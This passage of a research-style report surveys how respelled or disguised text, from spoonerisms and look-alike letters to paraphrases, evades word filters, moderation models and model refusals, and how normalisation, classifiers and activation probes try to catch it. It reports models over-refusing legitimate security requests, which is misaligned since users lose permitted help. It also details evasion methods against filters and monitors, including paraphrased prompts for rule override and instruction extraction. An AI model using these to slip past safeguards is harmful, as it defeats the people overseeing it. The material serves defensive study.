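| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

When requests contained look-alike letters, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones, and only Qwen still answered a large majority of the harmless requests. The results for harmful requests alone showed no damage, and Mistral even seemed to become much safer.

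The researchers also tested the note with normal letters to find out how much it contributed. Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, so the note alone caused most of its extra refusals. Qwen refused 12%, so the swapped letters caused its extra refusals. Someone who types "blushing crow" into a chatbot wouldn't normally attach a note about it, so Llama's result may be weak evidence of how it handles sound swaps alone.

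With a second set of unusual letters, Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests and Tülu only 44%, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument. Mistral refused every request, harmful or not, because it couldn't read the letters. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only harmful requests, although its refusals came from failed recovery rather than good decisions about compliance.

Even when a model doesn't refuse a request, its answer may be useless or harmless. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many answers were harmful, because their automatic judge wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the answers to harmless requests written in normal letters.

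They also tested Tülu at three stages of its training to see whether safety training carries over to look-alike letters. They measured the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, where a bigger gap is better. Between the first stage and the last, the gap grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in normal letters and from 20 to 46 in look-alike letters. The training helped about equally in both, but the model was still much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in look-alike letters.

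These four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best current ones. The evidence on leading models is more encouraging, though it covers jailbreaks in general rather than respellings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also seen progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. But AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

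Safeguards also vary between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no method that worked generally against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests but refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests. This may be because OpenAI's figure seems to count only the model's own refusals, while OpenAI's full system also uses trained classifiers to detect misuse. An operator who replaced those classifiers with a word list would lose their extra protection against respelled requests.

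### When refusals act like a word filter

A model's refusals can also depend too much on particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in defending computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

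*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found something similar in older Llama models, which had learned to refuse some harmless phrases because those phrases had appeared in harmful training examples. The more the researchers reworded the phrases, the less often the models refused them.

If a model refuses partly because it recognizes certain words, a respelling could both get past the filter and weaken the model's refusals. The filter's miss rate and the model's compliance rate would then rise together. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) argues that a safe model should refuse because it understands what the user wants, and that tests with openly harmful requests can overstate how well models do this.

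### Comparing a regular expression with a model's refusals

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to compare a string filter directly with a model's own refusals. The filter used eight regular expressions to catch wording common in known attempts to misuse chatbots. Maiorano put it in front of a simple stand-in program and sent 60 test prompts, then five paraphrases of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep each prompt's aim but avoid its telltale words.

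The filter targeted only two kinds of prompt. These are the numbers it blocked:

| Aim of the prompt | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Override the chatbot's rules | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Reveal its hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter missed 80% of prompts of the first kind before they were disguised and 95% afterward.

Maiorano then replaced the stand-in program with a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same filter, and the numbers were identical. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up, but cautions that this doesn't show safety training is weak in general.

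Even the narrower conclusion is doubtful because of how the study counted refusals. A response counted as blocked only if it contained the filter's fixed phrase, "cannot help with that", or if the server returned one of two error codes. If Gemini had refused in its own words, the study would probably have counted that as a failure to block. Maiorano also didn't test Gemini without the filter, so there is no separate figure for Gemini's own refusals.

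The study also used only 20 original prompts of the first kind, so the filter's true block rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 42%. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand, so some of the others may have lost the original aim. And paraphrasing changes the words themselves, not just their spelling. The study is good evidence that a short list of patterns is easy to evade, but it provides very little evidence about how often a model refuses what the filter lets through.

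### Matching the filter to the model

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) reports that three commercial models usually complied with a fraudulent request whose key word was misspelled. Schwarz didn't test the correct spelling, so the misspelling may have made no difference. In another test, Schwarz asked the same models to analyse a text containing respelled instructions. They recovered the instructions in all 300 trials but never acted on them.

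A simple filter can't flag a message it can't interpret. Schwarz recommends that safety checks approximate how the model interprets a message, so that they assess the same meaning the model acts on. Wei and colleagues similarly argued two years earlier that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

A filter on answers partly avoids this problem, because the model may undo the respelling when it replies. The filter fails if the model repeats the user's spelling, or if the answer covers the banned subject without using any listed word, which is easy once the conversation has established the subject. Wei and colleagues also warn that answers can be disguised just as requests can.

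String matching on answers works best for text with a predictable form. A program can often recognize an access key by its format, for example, whatever the user typed to obtain it. One of Maiorano's test systems removed passwords and personal details from answers. But it also limited how fast users could send requests, and that limit alone was enough to interrupt the attempts to extract secrets, so the study doesn't show how much the removal contributed.

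### Word lists in AI services and Chinese rules

AWS and Microsoft let their customers decide whether to use a word list, but China expects providers to have one. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024, calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each type of political, security or similar risk and at least 100 for each type of discrimination.

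In addition to keywords, the Chinese document calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Testing both sets would expose a model that refuses everything, which Zhang and colleagues found that tests using only harmful requests fail to do. But a model could meet both targets in normal spelling and still do badly with respelled questions.

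### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

The best-known failure of such a filter in a chatbot was a false alarm. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it.

Several other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name would prevent ChatGPT from repeating the mistake, but also from giving correct information about him.

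OpenAI didn't explain how the tool worked, but a string filter on answers would behave this way. The model began its answers normally and didn't refuse to use the names, but something outside it cut the answers off. This also affected other people called Brian Hood or David Mayer, because a filter that matches only the letters of a name can't distinguish between people who share it.

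## Filters that undo respellings before matching

A filter can undo most common respellings by running several kinds of normalisation in a row before it searches a message. A sound swap needs an extra step because the filter has to swap parts of two words back.

### A normalisation pipeline

A full pipeline might run these conversions in order:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alike characters | cru5hing bl0w | crushing blow |
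| Delete inserted symbols | crush\*ing bl-ow | crushing blow |
| Correct the spelling | crshing blw | crushing blow |
| Convert to pronunciation | krushing bloe | K R AH SH IH NG, B L OW |

The filter then searches the result for the entries on its list, which it has converted in the same way.

A filter needs to replace symbols that stand for letters before it deletes other symbols. Otherwise "crush!ng blow", where the exclamation mark stands for an "i", would become "crushng blow". Spelling correction can also interfere with pronunciation matching. A corrector might change "bloe" to "blue", which is only one letter away, and the pronunciation would then no longer match "blow". Searching both the corrected and the uncorrected version is safer.

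Look-alikes are a bigger problem than digits, because different alphabets contain letters that look the same. "Paypal" looks normal with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, but a computer treats it as a different string. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), from the body that maintains the standard set of computer characters, covers ways to detect such tricks. For text written from left to right, the Unicode Consortium recommends these steps:

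1. Split each accented character into a plain letter and a separate accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each character with a standard one that it resembles, so that "1" becomes "l" and "œ" becomes "oe".
4. Repeat the first step.

Two strings count as look-alikes if the filter converts them to the same string. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, points out that removing accents isn't enough by itself. A Cyrillic "а" has no accent to remove, so a filter needs a table that pairs it with the Latin letter.

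Normalisation can also erase real differences. In Persian, the words for "a letter" and "names" are distinguished by an invisible character, which a filter might strip out. Removing accents would erase the tone marks that distinguish many Vietnamese words. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that its test for lookalike characters may match too much, because if one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the test treats all three as alike.

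Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much normalisation helps a small trained model that labels harmful Polish text. They altered 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the model's labels changed. Then they repeated the test with a pipeline that replaces look-alike characters, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters.

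| Alteration | Labels changed without normalisation | Labels changed with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The pipeline deliberately doesn't restore accents, so that row stays the same. Digits are hard to reverse completely because one digit can stand for several letters. In the substitution table used for *Broken-Token*, for instance, both "i" and "l" become "1".

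These results are probably better than a real forum would get. Górski and colleagues made the alterations themselves, so they knew what to reverse, and they had already trained the model on three of the six kinds. They caution that the test doesn't cover people who adapt to the filter.

### Reversing a sound swap

None of these steps turns "blushing crow" back into "crushing blow". To catch it, a filter has to try undoing possible swaps:

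1. Take each pair of words that are next to each other or a few words apart.
2. Separate each word's opening consonants from the rest, giving "bl" and "ushing", and "cr" and "ow".
3. Exchange the openings, giving "crushing" and "blow".
4. Check whether the result is on the list.

Swapping the opening consonants of neighbouring words in "Losing the final was a blushing crow" gives "thosing le", "fe thinal", "winal fas", "as wa", "bla ushing" and "crushing blow". Only "crushing blow" is on the filter's list, so the filter catches the swap. The filter leaves "brushing snow" alone because "snushing brow" isn't on the list. A filter based on edit distance can't catch "blushing crow" without also blocking "brushing snow".

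This version handles only swaps of whole onsets. To undo "brushing clow", the filter also has to try swapping just the first consonants, and to undo "crowing blush", it has to swap "ow" and "ush". The one well-documented swap from TikTok, "blink in lio", is irregular. The basic version turns it into "link in blio" and misses it. Swapping only the first consonants gives "llink in bio", which matches "link in bio" once the filter also shortens repeated letters.

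The method works best when the list contains phrases, because single words cause many more false alarms. If the list contains "blow" by itself, the filter turns "black crow" into "crack blow" and blocks a message about a bird. The same thing can happen whenever a word starting with "bl" is near "know", "show" or "grow". Requiring both results to be real words wouldn't prevent the false alarm on "black crow", because "crack" is a word too.

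### When the spelling changes with the sound

A filter has to swap sounds to turn "queer old dean" back into "dear old queen", because swapping letters isn't enough. It can find the sounds by looking up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, such as the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. It also has to check words that aren't next to each other, because "old" separates the two swapped words.

Searching the dictionary by sound is easy. *Train & Constrain* (2024), a paper on generating tongue twisters, does this to find words that start with a chosen sound. Words missing from the dictionary are harder, because a program has to guess their pronunciation from their spelling. *MUST&P-SRL* (2023), a system for preparing text for speech research, converts spelling to pronunciation and then divides both into syllables. If the syllable counts differ, it marks the word for a person to correct. A live chat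 filter couldn't wait for that correction.

A filter shouldn't rely on sounds alone to undo swaps. In "bleavy how", the swapped form of "heavy blow", the dictionary gives "how" its usual pronunciation, so exchanging sounds produces a word that rhymes with "cow" instead of "blow". Exchanging letters gives "heavy blow". A filter that tries both methods would catch "bleavy how" and "queer old dean", but would have twice as many results to check.

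### Using a language model to reject bad matches

Chinese sound-alike puns cause a similar problem, as when "rubbish" (lā jī) becomes "spicy chicken" (là jī). *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that restores the original words in two stages.

The first stage looks for any stretch of text that sounds like a word on the list, ignoring tones and some differences between regional accents. With a good enough list, this should miss few sound-alikes, but it produces many false alarms. For instance, it matches the word for "clean" (gān jìng) to the word for "troll" (gàng jīng).

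In the second stage, a language model calculates the probability of the sentence as written and with the listed word in place of the match. The filter makes the replacement only if it raises the probability. If there are several possible replacements, the filter first makes the one that raises the probability most, then recalculates the rest, because each replacement changes the context for the others.

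The same comparison could help with sound swaps. "We saw a black crow" should be far more probable than "We saw a crack blow", so the filter would leave it alone. "Losing the final was a blushing crow" should be less probable than "Losing the final was a crushing blow", so the filter would act on it. The language model would only have to score messages in which swapping sounds produced a listed word, so most messages would never reach it.

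But probability is a less reliable guide when the hidden text is itself unusual. Ma and colleagues note that abusive writing differs from normal language. A model might therefore give a low probability even to a correctly restored insult.

### A spoonerism detector for Vietnamese

Pham and Pham (2018), in *Building a Spoonerism Detection System for Vietnamese*, combined swap rules with a language model to detect nói lái, the Vietnamese form of sound swapping. Written Vietnamese suits this approach because it puts a space between syllables, and its spelling follows pronunciation closely enough that the detector doesn't need a pronunciation dictionary. The detector works like this:

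1. It takes every pair of syllables up to four places apart.
2. It splits each syllable into an opening consonant, a vowel, a closing consonant and a tone.
3. It applies nine rules for exchanging these parts. One exchanges only the opening consonants, and another exchanges everything except the tones, as in "đầu tiên" and "tiền đâu". Eight further rules allow for letters that sound alike or that have to change after a swap, such as "c", "k" and "q".
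4. It discards results that break the rules of Vietnamese spelling.
5. If a swapped pair matches another pair in the same sentence, it marks both as a spoonerism.
6. It scores the swapped forms of the remaining pairs with a small language model, and accepts those that score above a threshold.
7. If two accepted pairs overlap, it keeps the one with the higher score.

A sentence of n syllables has n − 1 pairs of neighbours, n − 2 pairs two places apart, and so on up to n − 4 pairs four places apart. That adds up to 4n − 10 pairs, or 70 for a sentence of 20 syllables. Applying nine rules to each pair gives up to 630 swapped forms, not counting those from the extra rules for similar letters.

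The language model in step 6 estimates how likely syllables are to appear together, based on sequences of up to three syllables in 10,000 news articles. For neighbouring syllables, the threshold is a probability of about 1 in 800,000. Vietnamese spoonerisms often hide vulgar words, which are rare in news articles, so the detector also has a list of these words and gives preference to swapped forms that contain one.

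To test the detector, Pham and Pham collected 300 sentences containing spoonerisms from poems, folk tales, songs and other sources. They used half to set the thresholds and half for the test. They report the results as F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A detector that found every spoonerism but was right about only 10% of the items it flagged would have an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of 100% and 10% is 55%.

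| What the sentence contains | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the original and the swapped form | 99.21% | 91.30% | 95.09% |
| Only the swapped form | 66.67% | 63.16% | 64.87% |
| All test items | 95.17% | 87.90% | 91.39% |

The paper's headline F1 of 95.47% excludes spoonerisms that the rules don't cover. Including them lowers it to 91.39%. Even the lower score mostly reflects performance on easier sentences, those containing both forms, which make up nearly nine in ten test items.

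A sound swap is easy to detect when the sentence contains both forms. In "The blushing crow suffered a crushing blow", a program only has to notice that swapping sounds in one pair of words produces the other, which would rarely happen by chance. It doesn't have to judge whether "crushing blow" makes more sense. But someone trying to get past a filter would leave out "crushing blow", because an ordinary search would find it, so the relevant F1 for filter evasion is 64.87%.

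That figure is very uncertain. The paper lists only 18 test items of this kind, so finding one more or one fewer would change the recall by more than five percentage points. The recall of 63.16% also fits 12 out of 19 better than any number out of 18.

A word filter should also have an easier task than the detector, because it only has to find phrases on its list, not any hidden phrase. But every test sentence contained a spoonerism, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on ordinary messages, which would make up almost all the messages on a real forum.

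### Flagging odd text without restoring it

A filter can also look for signs that someone has altered the text, without working out what it originally said. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022), Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues trained a model to find altered words in five languages and identify the type of alteration. They made training examples by replacing letters with look-alikes, inserting punctuation or exchanging syllables within a word, as when "vacuna", Spanish for "vaccine", becomes "nacuva". The model had more misses and false alarms with exchanged syllables than with the other two types. Exchanging syllables introduces no strange characters, and a swap between two words that produces two other real words should be even harder to detect.

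*Broken-Token* uses a simpler sign, a low average number of characters per token. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, divided 613 characters of a Martin Luther King speech into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each. The same passage disguised with a simple letter code became 294 tokens, an average of 2.1. The filter flags text that averages below 2.92 characters per token with this tokenizer, and the thresholds for the other three tokenizers in the study are slightly lower.

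The researchers tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five disguised forms: binary, Base64 encoding, a letter code, reversed text and digits in place of letters. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9% for every tokenizer and type of disguise. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it was 99.8% on all prompts combined.

Those figures don't rule out a noticeable number of false alarms. Five-sixths of the prompts were disguised, so if all the errors in that last figure were false alarms, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the normal prompts. A busy chatbot receives mostly normal prompts, so even a much lower rate could cause many interruptions.

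A short disguised passage barely changes the average number of characters per token in a long message, so the researchers also checked the text a few tokens at a time. Chinese and Arabic text normally has few characters per token, so the filter needs a second tokenizer to recognize those languages.

The researchers didn't test sound swaps, but the filter would probably miss those that produce ordinary words. "Blushing crow" has 13 characters, including the space, and would have to split into at least five tokens to fall below 2.92 characters per token. Two ordinary words are unlikely to split that much. "Bleavy how" has ten characters and would need four tokens, so a check of a few tokens at a time might flag it, though it might also flag an unusual surname.

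### The cost of adding rules

Every extra rule gives the filter more chances to match something innocent. Suppose each swapped form has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the list by accident (an invented figure). An innocent message with 630 swapped forms would then have about a 0.6% chance of causing a false alarm, so 10,000 such messages would cause about 63. Checking only neighbouring words would reduce false alarms but miss "queer old dean", where the swapped words are not next to each other.

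Each rule also covers only one kind of respelling, and people can switch to another. Kaushik and Hasan describe a Roblox user who kept trying to name another platform after the filter masked its name. The user tried an abbreviation, asked why the name turned into hash marks, then described how the name started and ended. No normalisation step would restore a name from that description. Splitting a word over several messages also defeats a filter that checks each message separately, so the researchers recommend checking consecutive messages together.

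Even so, Kaushik and Hasan recommend keeping regular expressions and approximate string matching alongside language models, with regularly updated lists of slang and code words. Many of the respellings they saw were simple, and they argue that string methods might catch these better and faster than a language model, and with less computing power. Language models could then be used for serious problems such as grooming, where detection depends on the meaning of a whole conversation. They didn't build or test such a combination.

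They also suggest saving slower, more thorough checks for users whose messages the filter has already blocked many times, since a small number of people sent most of the masked messages in their recordings. An operator could likewise apply a swap-reversing filter only to these users. Most users would then never get a false alarm for mentioning a black crow, but the filter would miss anyone whose sound swaps had avoided blocking from the start.

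## Language models as moderators

A filter that reverses sound swaps works only if its programmer has thought of the right rules. The alternative is to have a language model check the text, so that the check recovers "crushing blow" from "blushing crow" about as well as the chatbot does. An operator can do this with:

- a separate moderation model, which reads each message and judges whether it breaks the rules
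- the chatbot's own model, which judges each message before answering it
- a monitor that reads the chatbot's internal activity, meaning the vectors the model computes as it processes the text

### Moderation models and respelled text

Moderation models that do well on standard tests can do poorly on others. Roblox's report on its own model, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), gives F1 scores of 91.9% and 89.5% on two public collections of prompts. But some rival models that did well on public tests scored below 30% on Roblox's own test, which uses more detailed rules. A high score on one test may not carry over to unfamiliar rules or spellings.

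*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much respelling matters in Korean. Language experts derived rules from respellings in reviews on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. Some rules change sounds or substitute look-alikes. Another reorders syllables, so that "o-raen-man-e" ("after a long time") becomes "o-man-raen-e". This is close to a sound swap, except that both syllables belong to the same word.

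The researchers applied two to four kinds of respelling at once to toxic and neutral sentences. They then trained three small models on either the normal or the respelled sentences. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Trained on normal text, tested on normal | Trained on normal text, tested on respelled | Trained on respelled text, tested on normal | Trained on respelled text, tested on respelled |
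|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.9 | 70.0 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| XLM-R | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 89.6 |

XLM-R was the best of the three models on normal text and the worst on respelled text. Training on respelled sentences fixed most of the problem and didn't make any of the models worse on normal spelling. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the scores only show how the models handle the kinds of respelling they were trained on.

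People keep inventing new respellings, and *ContiGuard* warns that a detector can forget old ones as it learns new ones. The paper proposes having a language model write a note about what each message might mean and which parts might be toxic, which the detector combines with the original text. For "blushing crow", the note might include "crushing blow", but only if the language model recognizes the swap. The detector also keeps some older examples, and its training discourages it from changing how it represents them.

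### Misses and false alarms on real posts

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models as moderators on 500 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote. Every post contained a sound-based respelling by a real user. Half the posts were offensive, and the rest were mostly jokes or typing errors. The table includes two variations on the normal prompt for GPT-4o:

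| Model | Offensive posts missed (of 250) | Harmless posts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 157 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, given the pronunciation | 125 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 104 | 38 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 |

Even o3-mini, which had the highest F1 score, missed 46% of the offensive posts. All the models had far more misses than false alarms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found the same tendency in specialised moderation models, which often let harmful text through to avoid blocking harmless text.

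Telling GPT-4o to reason made it miss more posts. One missed post appears to say that a building is sheltered from the wind, but sounds like an insult when read aloud. GPT-4o reasoned about the literal meaning, which is not rude, and classified the post as harmless. A moderator could likewise take "blushing crow" literally.

Written reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 recover respelled Chinese idioms, but in that test the researchers asked for the original words. A model working as a moderator has to detect a possible respelling before it can work out the original words. Guo and colleagues got better results by adding the pinyin spelling of each post to the prompt, so the model did not have to come up with the sounds itself. A model moderating English posts could similarly receive a phonetic transcription, though it would still have to detect that two sounds had been swapped.

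The models did much better on some respellings than on others. Qwen2.5 72B had an F1 score of 0.89 when Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, but only 0.57 when other Chinese characters replaced them. Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, as a digit does in "bl0w", whereas a different Chinese character may look normal. This suggests that models may also struggle with sound swaps that produce ordinary words.

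It is also not fully clear how models recover the words they do recognize. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese reviews, cites earlier tests in which models often relied on memorized patterns when reading sound-based substitutions. A moderator that works this way might catch "blushing crow", which is in dictionaries, but miss a newly invented swap.

### When a moderator becomes too suspicious

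A developer can reduce misses by showing a model some respelled examples, but the model may learn to flag anything odd. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of 20,087 toxic texts with eight kinds of respelling. One kind replaces characters with sound-alikes, and another changes their order, which can turn the Chinese for "at sea" into "Shanghai". Native speakers rated the texts for readability, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5.

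After extra training on just ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for two of the eight kinds rose from less than 60% to over 98%. But its false-alarm rate on normal text also rose, from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers checked the model's answers and concluded that it still didn't understand the respelled text.

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 contain a respelled forbidden phrase. Before the extra training, a moderator with these error rates would catch fewer than 60 of the 100 and wrongly block 198 innocent posts. Afterward it would catch 98 and wrongly block at least 2,970, so only about one blocked post in 30 would be forbidden. Most forums would be better off with the original model. The retrained model would still score higher on a test that used only toxic posts, because such a test doesn't count innocent posts that are wrongly blocked.

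### Cost and delay

A moderation model that writes out its reasoning can take seconds to check a message. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports average delays from 0.04 seconds for the fastest open model in one set of tests to 3.7 seconds for ThinkGuard, a reasoning model. It concludes that detailed prompts and written reasoning make moderation more robust but require substantially more computing.

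Running a cheap model on everything and a better one on whatever looks suspicious can save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with trained classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier passes about 10% of conversations to a second one, which costs about three times as much to run. Many false alarms are acceptable from the first classifier because it doesn't block anything itself.

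As with Roblox's chat filter, the better model never sees a message that the cheap one considers normal, which may include "blushing crow".

Anthropic's newer classifier also judges each answer together with its question, whereas an earlier version used separate classifiers for questions and answers. If a user asks about a "blushing crow" and the chatbot repeats that phrase throughout its answer, the answer may look harmless by itself, but the question may contain the clue to what the phrase means. The newer classifier checks the answer in batches as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop the answer partway through.

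### A model that judges its own input

An operator can also ask the chatbot's own model whether a message breaks the rules before asking it to answer. Refusal training, by contrast, makes that decision part of answering. The separate check can read exactly what the chatbot can, because both use the same model. However, it requires an extra run of an expensive model for every message, which can add seconds of delay, as in the study of Ethereum messages.

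*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model that can recover the words of a message will always judge it correctly, because it used the same seven models for recovery and for detection. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-VL 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

The researchers built their test in four steps:

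1. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing misinformation about COVID-19.
2. They checked that GPT-4o classified every sentence as misinformation.
3. They had GPT-4o pick the six words in each sentence that most influenced its decision.
4. A researcher changed these words one after another, starting with the most influential, to produce five levels of alteration. About 10% of the sentence had changed at the first level and about 50% at the fifth.

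The researchers repeated the last step with seven strategies, which gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered sentences. In the detection test, each model had to decide whether a sentence contained misinformation. The researchers ran each detection test three times and took the majority answer. In the recovery test, the model had to restore the altered words, and a result counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

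They expected performance to fall along an S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

U is the share of readers who understand a message, d is the level of alteration, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. β is the level of alteration at which U falls to one half, which Fillies and colleagues call the "majority understandable modulation" threshold. Beyond it, most readers don't understand the message. The threshold depends on what readers already know, so "blink in lio" might be below it for regular TikTok users and above it for everybody else.

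A writer trying to evade moderation wants a message that people understand and the detector doesn't flag. If D(d) is the detector's chance of flagging the message, the writer's best level maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)). This product is much like the recovery rate times the miss rate for a chatbot behind a string filter, except that here the reader is a person and the detector is a language model.

The researchers estimated a halfway point for each model, strategy and test. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, in levels of alteration, which correspond roughly to the number of altered words:

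| Strategy | Detection falls to half | Recovery falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Altered spelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Phonetic spelling | above 5 | above 5 |
| Altered spelling that makes a non-word | above 5 | above 5 |

About 2.7 code words were enough to get half the sentences past GPT-4o-mini, although another table in the paper gives 3.7. When the altered spellings were non-words, such as words with digits in place of letters, the model still caught more than 80% of sentences at the highest level of alteration. Phonetic spellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid" had little effect on most of the models. Across the 49 combinations of seven models and seven strategies, detection fell significantly as alteration increased in 42, and recovery fell significantly in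 33.

The strategy closest to "blushing crow" turns a word into another real word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast could restore most of these words at every level, but they stopped flagging most of the sentences after three or four alterations. The models seem to have been able to undo the respellings when asked to, but often failed to do so when asked about misinformation. A model that judges its own input could therefore approve a message and then recover its meaning while answering. It might help to ask the model to restore any altered words before judging the message.

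The opposite happened with code words. GPT-4o-mini restored only 40% of them when a sentence contained just one, yet it still flagged most of those sentences. Fillies and colleagues suggest that a model can detect an odd pattern without identifying its meaning. But every sentence in the test contained misinformation, so the test could not measure false alarms.

Code words and paraphrases may also change what a sentence means. If someone replaces enough words in a false claim about masks, the result, read literally, might no longer be about masks, and "not misinformation" would be a defensible answer. Scoring that answer as an error would make detection look worse than it is.

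The experiment covers only English sentences about COVID-19, and a researcher made the alterations instead of collecting them from real users. No human readers took part, so the understanding thresholds apply only to language models. The experiment did not test sound swaps or compare the models with a string filter. Most of the models were old by the time the paper came out in 2026, and much stronger ones have since replaced even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

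### Monitors of internal activity

A monitor of internal activity doesn't have to decode a respelling itself. If the chatbot works out that "blushing crow" means "crushing blow", its vectors may come to resemble those for the normal phrase, and the monitor can react to that. If it doesn't, it can't act on the hidden meaning. This is close to the kind of check Schwarz recommends.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, like those researchers have used to look for phonemes. Cunningham and colleagues trained one on the activity in all of Claude's layers:

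P(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token, W is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the result to a probability.

The model already computes ψ to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe should also add negligible delay.

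A probe has to make predictions before a sentence ends. Nothing is wrong with "Losing the final was a blushing" until the next word arrives. But the training data labels only whole conversations as harmful or harmless, so ordinary training would penalize the probe for giving a low harm score to the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can keep its score low until evidence of harm appears. The method also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

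In Anthropic's latest system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier. The final decision combines the scores of both. They tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either one alone. These are Anthropic's figures for four systems, with the cost of the oldest set at 100:

| System | Relative cost | Share of real queries refused |
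|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate, one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries may have deserved refusal, so the false-alarm rate may be lower. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for weaknesses in this system and found one serious one, a lower rate per attempt than for the other three.

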